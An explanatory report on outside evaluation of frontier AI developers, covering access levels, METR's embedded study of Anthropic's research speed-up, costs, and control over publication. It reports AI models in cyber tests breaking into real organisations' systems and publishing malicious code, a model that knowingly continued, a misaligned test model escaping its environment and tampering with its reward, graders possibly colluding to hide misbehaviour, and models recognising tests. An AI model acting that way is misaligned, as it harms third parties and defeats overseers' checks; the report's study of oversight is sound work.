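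Four teams looked for the model's objective without being told what it was. Three could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

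With only four teams, the result could be due to chance. If one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was still a one in four chance that the team with the least access would be the one to fail. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained the documents about the errors. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, there might be no such documents to find. But the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell a successful investigation from a confident mistake, which investigators of real models usually can't do.

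### From outputs to internal records

The most limited access a developer can give outside testers lets them send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

Testing a version of the model without safeguards, like the helpful-only Astra that SecureBio tested, helps testers find what ordinary tests and reports miss. Access to the chain of thought also lets them see part of how the model reached its answer.

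Investigators can use the weights to examine the model's internal activity and train it further, and the training data to look for where a behaviour came from. They can learn about the company from staff and internal records, including who uses the model, what permissions it has and what happened when something went wrong.

Developers can grant access in a different order from this one. METR and Redwood could question OpenAI's staff about the Hugging Face break-in but could not run the model involved.

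### The argument against relying on outputs

Casper et al. (2024) argued that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) build on that argument in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so they are not independent assessments.

Testers cannot try every possible input, so what they find depends on which prompts they think of. Methods based on outputs have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so testers who never use the trigger will not see it.

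Testers can miss rare behaviour even when they have the right prompt. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who try the prompt 1,000 times have about a 10% chance of seeing that answer. If customers send the same prompt a million times, they will get the dangerous answer about 100 times.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token and choosing one. If deeper access lets testers read these probabilities, they can multiply the ones for each token in a particular answer to find out how likely the model is to give it, without waiting for it to appear. This works best when they know which answer to look for, because a dangerous instruction can be phrased in many ways.

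Testers with access to gradients can also search for attacks systematically, because a gradient shows which small changes to the input or the weights would make a chosen output more likely. If they can fine-tune the model, they may bring out abilities that prompting did not reveal, which gives a more reliable estimate of the most it can do.

The argument for deeper access is strongest when a test finds nothing. If AISI had never seen Astra attack simulated software suppliers, that would have been only weak evidence that the model wouldn't.

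Charnock and colleagues also expect deeper access to reduce false alarms, because evaluators with more time and context can repeat tests and learn more about what a high score means.

### Three levels for the EU Code

The EU Code requires developers to give outside evaluators suitable access but doesn't define what this means in practice. The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues proposes three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it.

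| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching term in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries and answers, sometimes with raw reasoning or versions without refusals | Minimal: for example, the system prompt, topics left out of the training data and a list of safeguards | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
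| AL2, "grey-box" | Also token probabilities, some internal activity and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Substantial: for example, the methods and sample sizes of internal tests, and how well the safety filters perform | "State of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to internal activity and gradients, with freer fine-tuning | Comprehensive: for example, full internal test reports, red-teaming transcripts and controlled searches of the training data | "More innovative" processes | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

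The term "best practice" sounds odd for the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the Code's terms using their own interpretation, which they expect may change.

Access to raw reasoning traces or to a version without safeguards still counts as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only what the model writes. Many of the tests outsiders ran on Astra would therefore belong to the lowest level of access, even though SecureBio could see much more than a customer.

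The information can be very limited at that level. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR learned from this that OpenAI knew of no conflict, but not how hard OpenAI had looked for one. Full test reports would have let METR judge that for itself.

Time also limits how much evaluators can learn from deeper access. With three weeks or less, they can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to gradients would probably have added little to their work if they had no time to build tools that used them.

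Under the scheme, a developer would often choose the level based on its own light tests. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on when to involve outsiders has the same weakness.

The levels are also designed for testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The paper's lists include documents about company safeguards, but not staff interviews or inspection of live systems. Evaluators with such access found gaps in the monitoring of internal agents at Anthropic (METR, 2026) and, according to CNA, at OpenAI. Testing the released model could not have revealed these gaps.

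### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 provide the best comparison between a deep investigation and a company's own reports, because both covered the same subject at nearly the same time.

Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In other words, AI would let the company make two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

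In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. It rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was noticeably less confident about this than before, because models had saturated its best tests. In September, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 said the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

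METR's two November documents seem to conflict with this. In its acceleration report, METR put the pace at about twice the earlier rate, and in its review of the Risk Report, it thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

It is tempting to conclude that METR caught Anthropic in an error. But the documents cover different models and answer different questions.

| Document | Models covered | What it estimates | Finding |
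|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August 14 | Those up to July 15; also discloses the unreleased Model 2 | Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the resulting risk | Less than a doubling; risk low |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | Released with Opus 5.5 | How much progress has sped up | At least 1.5 times |
| METR's review of the Risk Report, November 5 | Those Anthropic had on July 15 | Whether the risk was low and whether the models had crossed the threshold | Risk low; threshold plausibly crossed |
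| METR's acceleration report, November 5 | Those up to October, including unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4 | How much faster progress is than between March 2024 and October 2025, whatever the cause | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The Risk Report covers the period to July 15, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. Model 3 finished training in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express, so Anthropic could not have put their scores in the August report.

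Adding the internal models to the chart also makes it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Someone could argue that from the public models alone, thezvi points out.

### What counts as a doubling

METR's 1.9 comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then began to rise by 19, the speed-up would be 1.9. That figure includes every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's threshold concerns only progress due to AI.

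METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, Infobae reports, but calls that figure very uncertain. At exactly 80%, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast, which is less than double. The total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 for AI's share to double the pace. METR's range runs up to 3, so by this calculation AI may or may not have doubled the pace.

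The starting points also differ. Anthropic's definition compares progress with the rate before AI assistance, but METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, when some Anthropic staff were probably already using AI at work. If so, AI has sped up progress by more than METR's comparison suggests.

METR's estimate of 1.97, which it got from Anthropic's private numbers, is consistent with the company's claim of "less than a factor of 2", although 80,000 Hours contrasts the two. METR's 95% interval extends well to either side of 2, so the benchmark data can't show whether the true factor is above or below 2.

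The acceleration report therefore doesn't contradict what Anthropic said in August. METR's separate review comes closer to disagreeing, because it covers the same models as the Risk Report. Anthropic believed the models had not crossed the threshold, while METR thought they plausibly had. This is mostly a difference in confidence. METR could also accept that the risk was low, since AI can speed up research before any model can cause a catastrophe.

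Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the acceleration report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that it "looks like" the threshold has been crossed.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the line, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. If that is right, the company reached METR's more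 worried conclusion within weeks.

### What the 11 weeks added

METR had already questioned Anthropic's reasoning in the previous Risk Report, when it had less access. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. After seeing some non-public material, METR decided that the report did not adequately support this claim. A few extra documents were enough to find a weak argument, but estimating how fast progress actually was required far more data.

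Someone working from public information could also have measured the wrong thing. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used this to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he is right, researchers' output is not the same as the company's pace of progress.

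In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Speeding up some tasks can also speed up the whole project much less. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half to waiting for experiments that run no faster, the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

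Inside the company, METR could look for other explanations of the speed-up. It had figures on training compute, staff numbers, data efficiency and spending on AI agents, and company records of which staff had contributed to which advances. It became confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to 80,000 Hours, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, because progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours.

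This investigation changed the minds of some well-informed people. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, thezvi writes, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi was not surprised, because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. He has a point about the numbers, since Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 and then 1.7 times in its own cards. METR mainly contributed independent confirmation and a better account of the cause.

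### Whether access is evidence

The most obvious objection to deeper access is that it doesn't guarantee useful results. An evaluator can spend weeks in a company's offices and still ask the wrong questions or misread the answers. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which the think tank Brookings published in September 2026, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators in, asks how to make sure the results are useful.

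The acceleration report shows how much room for interpretation remains. The philosopher Toby Ord accepts METR's benchmark scores but reads them differently. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for that, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR had tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and nearly every version still gave a figure of around 2. But those checks don't settle whether Mythos should count as part of the trend.

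Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were just the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That evidence may justify METR's confidence, but Ord can't check it.

The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies than when it is compared with its own past. Anthropic may have been catching up with them, though METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced, according to 80,000 Hours. Neither comparison shows whether messier work, which is hard to grade, has sped up as much.

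METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic down also changed several times as it got more detailed information. It ended with low confidence that nothing would slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months. If METR had stopped a few weeks earlier, it might have reported a different view. This is a reason to allow longer access, but also to treat METR's final view as provisional.

The objection is right that access alone proves nothing, but access let METR rule out faster growth in compute as the explanation, which a reader of system cards could not have done. The value of other findings depends on whether the evaluators tested alternative explanations and whether anyone can check their reasoning.

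A second objection is that there are too few cases. Suppose three deep investigations each find something important that ordinary tests missed. If assessors had picked the three at random, they could say with 95% confidence that ordinary tests miss something important in more than 37% of cases, because at any lower rate, all three investigations would find something less than 5% of the time.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often light methods fail, because the companies weren't chosen at random. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in, and METR and Redwood first visited OpenAI because something had already gone wrong. Companies that volunteer may be more careful than the rest, so their problems would understate those elsewhere. Or they may invite evaluators to look at the areas that worry them most, which would make ordinary tests look worse than they are. It is unclear which effect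 is larger. The hidden-objective experiment doesn't provide a failure rate either, because its researchers planted the problem themselves.

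## What deep assessments cost in time, staff, computing and risk

An auditor who can't see inside a model could ask instead for other resources, such as more queries or a better tool for analysing the answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far access and these other resources can replace one another. If they can, an auditor could still do the job without some of the access that a developer wants to withhold to protect trade secrets.

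The auditor in Goyal and colleagues' experiments is a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do one audit task on another model. They varied how many of the model's internal layers the probe could see, how many queries it got, and how large it was. They call the probe's size "compute", so the word doesn't refer here to money or to the computing needed to run the model. They ran each combination 64 times on cases where they knew the right answer, then looked for combinations that did equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries matches one with more access and few queries, an auditor can trade access for queries.

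How far more queries and a larger probe can make up for less access to the model depends on the task. They helped most when the probe had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access to the model's internals added little there, because the answer is already in its outputs. In a second task, a dishonest developer answered queries with the model's response to a different input. A probe that saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had.

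The third task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internal layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With access to one layer, they averaged 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, a developer could spare the auditor from collecting thousands of transcripts by opening a single layer, and opening more would add almost nothing.

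These experiments are small, with the largest probe having about 200,000 parameters, and none of the tasks involved company records or staff interviews. They can't show whether more queries could have replaced METR's weeks inside Anthropic, but they are a good reason to decide question by question what an auditor needs.

### Days and weeks

Most outside assessments of frontier models have been short.

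| Assessment | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Model and its reasoning | 3 days |
| METR's test of GPT-4.5 | Model | Access began a week before release |
| METR's check of Claude Opus 5.5 | Model | 10 business days |
| Three researchers on the Hugging Face break-in | On site at OpenAI | 6 days |
| One METR researcher on Anthropic's monitoring of agents | Employee-like | 3 weeks |
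| Two researchers, from METR and Redwood, on OpenAI's monitoring | On site, with an escort | 3 weeks |
| METR's study of four companies | Internal models and confidential information | One month, with the report two months later |
| METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data and staff | 11 weeks |

The GPT-4.5 entry comes from a copy of METR's note kept by Longterm Wiki. Developers and evaluators don't always disclose how long the testers had. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the two model versions, the access to raw reasoning and the setup guide it received, but doesn't say how much time it had for testing. A reader who doesn't know whether the testers had three days or three weeks can't tell how much a clean result means.

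The three on-site projects at Anthropic and OpenAI took at most 63 working days in total, or about three months of one person's time, not counting preparation and writing. The break-in investigation was planned for two days. Charnock and colleagues explain that it grew to six because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to settle questions and fix gaps in earlier drafts. According to Goyal and colleagues, it still covered only seven questions that the parties had agreed in advance.

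Document reviews can be faster. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, nine days after receiving a revised version.

The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of a minimum, twice what METR had for Opus 5.5. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies will also often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning, extra tools and more computing power for each answer as examples of what this can involve when testers draw out a model's abilities.

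The lead on Epoch AI's index of overall capability has changed hands about every seven weeks. If one company waits four weeks for a test and its rivals don't, it gives up more than half the time it could expect to spend in the lead. METR's study of four companies took 13 weeks from the start of its assessment window to publication, long enough for the lead to change almost twice. Delays matter less when assessing something like a monitoring system, which may outlast several models, although companies change those systems often too.

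### Too few evaluators

Staff seem to be a tighter constraint than money, at least for METR. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to burden evaluators relatively more than developers, because so few organisations can do them. Those organisations might have to take staff off pre-release testing. An evaluator would need expertise comparable to that of a company's senior researchers to judge whether the company's alignment methods will work on its next models, and developers presumably want to hire the same people.

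Some safeguards could make recruitment even harder. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor of a company they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before taking paid work from banks they supervised. The wait protects the assessed company's secrets, but researchers who expect to move between evaluators and developers may prefer to start at a developer.

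Continuous assessment would need far more people than the pilots did. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Placing two evaluators at each of the five companies with which METR has piloted risk assessments would require ten people full-time. At 220 working days a year each, they would work 2,200 days a year, about 35 times the on-site work so far. Ten is still a small number for an industry of this size, and $71 million could pay for them many times over. But each would need a company's trust, knowledge of its systems and enough experience to notice what the company's own staff had missed.

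Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But an organisation that holds confidential material from several developers is an obvious target, so it has to spend some of its money on security.

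### What the company pays

A developer that hosts evaluators has to vet them, supply laptops and workspaces, and often escort them. Its lawyers may have to review documents to remove personal data and anything outside the agreed scope. Tests on live monitoring systems can set off false alarms, although the developer can label the evaluators' traffic so that staff recognise it. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh these burdens, though they don't quantify either. Much of the work resembles taking on a new employee, and some of the evidence could be reused in the reports on internal use that California requires.

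Legal exposure is harder to limit. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company might worry that an honest account of its weaknesses will reach someone who is suing it. A confidentiality agreement can't remove that risk, because a court can override the agreement.

Computing costs vary widely. One run of AISI's hardest hacking test cost $168, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia's A100 chips, on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks. That would keep 1,000 chips busy for about 29 days. At $1.50 an hour, the search would cost about $1 million. A leading developer can afford that for every flagship model, but few outside groups could, so most would depend on the developer to supply the computing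 power.

### What delay costs

Delay can slow a company's own research as well as its sales. OpenAI took an internal system down for more testing "at expense to internal acceleration", according to an employee who posts as roon and is quoted by thezvi. roon saw this as a good sign for safety. thezvi agreed that the decision was good news, but thought it was bad news that anyone would find it remarkable.

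Some people argue that delaying a release can also reduce safety. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing software flaws than at using them in real attacks. It argues that broad access therefore gives defenders a chance to repair their systems, and that this chance may shrink as models get better at attacking. But at the US government's request, it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners. After Anthropic suspended its latest models, the founder of one customer, the email security company Sublime Security, similarly said that access to Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

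The argument works well for hacking, where the same skill serves attackers and defenders. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because weaknesses in the human body can't be fixed in a few weeks the way software flaws can. Even for hacking, a company can give selected defenders early access while testing continues, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Early access doesn't help a small hospital or a volunteer software project that wasn't selected.

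A deep assessment doesn't always have to delay a release. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can test saved versions of a model during training, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Investigations of a company's monitoring or permissions don't have to be tied to a release. The delay comes mostly from tests that have to use the final model, and developers tend to squeeze these tests into a few days.

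### When the test does the damage

To measure how well a model can hack, testers have to remove the safeguards that would stop it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations.

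The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious code in a public software library. The code stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

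Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who ran an exercise a few hundred times would probably never see this, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of such tests should expect it. Detection was also slow. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Both claims are plausible, but the second offers little reassurance about these tests, which exist to measure what a model can do without safeguards. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped.

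Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began the review. It soon restarted the internal ones. External tests of unreleased models stayed on hold longer, but had resumed by August 31 under new conditions, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic says outside testers should normally cut the test environment off from the internet and check this before every evaluation. Before starting, they should have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision. They should also confirm that each exercise is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. A monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

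These precautions are sensible, but they make outside testing slower and more expensive, and may make it less realistic. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the test where it took unauthorised actions, and a real attacker would have internet access too. Under the new rules, outside testers who need internet access for an unreleased model have to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably catch and stop a run that goes too far. The pause also prevented outsiders from measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's unreleased models for several weeks.

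### Whether software can do the work

If software could do most of a deep assessment, evaluators could repeat it for every model. Parts of the work are already automatic, such as OpenAI's search for jailbreaks, which the company planned to keep running after release. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents within two days of starting its review, which would hardly have been possible if people had read every transcript.

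Rare events are a problem for automatic reviewers. An AI reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts would raise about 1,410 false alarms in a set like Anthropic's and catch at most six real cases. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 15 working days to check them all, as long as METR's researcher spent on Anthropic's monitoring. Because more than 99% of the flags would be false, a tired reviewer might start to dismiss them without checking properly.

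Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, the tasks on which a model learns. In the spring of 2026 it flagged over 10% of the environments in its main training mix, for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could win by cheating. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened. These cases are a fair reply to the claim that AI reviewers are too unreliable to use.

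Still, these tools can become much less reliable on unfamiliar problems. With the most data and access, the lie detectors built by Goyal and colleagues scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from but averaged 0.67 on new kinds, which means they ranked a lie and an honest reply the wrong way round about a third of the time. On one kind of lie, the detector for a Llama model did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, probably because the detectors learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An evaluator who saw only the first score would trust the detectors far too much. An AI agent that can plan an investigation and ask follow-up questions might adapt better than these simple detectors, but the agents that METR and Redwood used on the Hugging Face break-in were often unreliable.

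Anthropic tested its automated alignment evaluations on a model it knew to be misaligned, which it had trained on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. Yet the evaluations did not detect severe misalignment, according to Charnock and colleagues. The simulations that exposed it drew on real incidents from that summer, so people first had to learn what to look for.

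The same was true of the models Anthropic had released. After studying its cyber incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added an automated exercise, with a misconfigured environment and no legitimate solution, that it can run on every new model with few resources.

It would be sensible for AI graders to read every transcript and for people to check a sample, including some that the graders had passed. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of this for monitoring models after release. They also relay a warning from Anthropic that a grader model might cooperate with the model it is grading to hide misbehaviour. For tests during training, they suggest that evaluators could write the tests and developers could run them on each saved version of a model. But a fixed test becomes less useful as models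 learn to recognise it. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Someone would have to keep writing new tests, which takes the same scarce experts.

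## Who decides what is published, and how independent evaluators are

Before an outside evaluator sees anything confidential, it signs a contract that limits what it may disclose. After the evaluation, it writes up its findings, often in a private version for the company first. The company's staff read the draft and, depending on the contract, may suggest corrections, remove passages or refuse permission to publish.

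Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Depending on what the contract treats as confidential, the developer might be able to block critical findings as well as trade secrets. For example, a conclusion that the developer's monitoring misses many attacks also rests on confidential information.

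### The terms METR has worked under

OpenAI had to review and approve METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR explains in a footnote that the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not interfere with judgements about risk. METR changed no conclusions because of the review, and it could publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

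The redactions from METR's earlier report on GPT-5 show what a company may remove in such a review. METR's Lucas Sato listed them as details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. The extracts still seem a loss, because readers could have used them to check METR's interpretation of the model's behaviour.

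The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, published a month before the Sol post, had no right to approve the final text, but they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its choices. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

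The bigger weakness was that a company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of any of its non-public information. METR wrote its private reports before that stage, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about it and then leave without the public knowing. If six companies joined such a study and the two with the worst results dropped out, readers would get an accurate report on four companies but too favourable a picture of the industry. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

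METR set out new terms in a statement of its approach to risk assessment on October 14, 2026. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In its November report on the pace of research at Anthropic, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

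Marking where evidence has been left out is much better than omitting it silently, but readers still can't examine that evidence. According to Infobae, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

| METR's work in 2026 | Could the company stop publication? | What could it redact? | What do readers learn about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No right to approve the report, but each company could withdraw silently beforehand | Its own non-public information | Only those METR considered highly relevant |
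| Post on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes, where the post depended on non-public information | Confidential material | That the review changed no conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Yes | Any part | That Anthropic made none |
| Report on the pace of research at Anthropic, November | METR could share its main conclusions freely | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, and its stated reason |
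| Embedded team at Anthropic, since October | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrow categories agreed in advance | METR can publicly dispute them |

The terms have not improved steadily. OpenAI had to approve the Sol post, even though METR had earlier published a report on four companies without the companies' approval. On October 20, five days after Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto the embedded team's findings, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. They had begun the review under an older arrangement, and they made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each report, even when they trust the evaluator.

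### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one source.

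Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while establishing a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters' sources were anonymous, so it's hard to tell how far either company had changed its position.

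A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

NDTV describes three tiers for evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

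Anthropic has some reason to be more careful with newcomers, who may not know which details are sensitive. But newcomers also have the most to gain by pleasing the company. In this review, SecureBio is writing about Anthropic, which will then consider giving it more access and publication rights.

In November, OpenAI announced four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out how much their terms differ. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one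 METR proposed in October.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, concludes that this falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised. That seems right based on the published terms, although four months is longer than the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic. A right to publish matters less if the company has already decided whom the evaluators can question. Goodfire will also help OpenAI debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, so it may end up judging its own work.

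In a public letter in September, evaluators asked for three minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. METR's embedded team at Anthropic comes close to having the first two. The news reports do not mention protection from retaliation, such as a guarantee that evaluators will keep their access after a critical report.

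### What developers want to protect

Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. The first concern is easy to accept, because an evaluator who publishes an unfixed flaw in a company's monitoring shows attackers what to exploit.

Developers also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors. According to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once. An observer might catch a leak, but employees may be less frank in front of a colleague, so METR has good reason to want private interviews.

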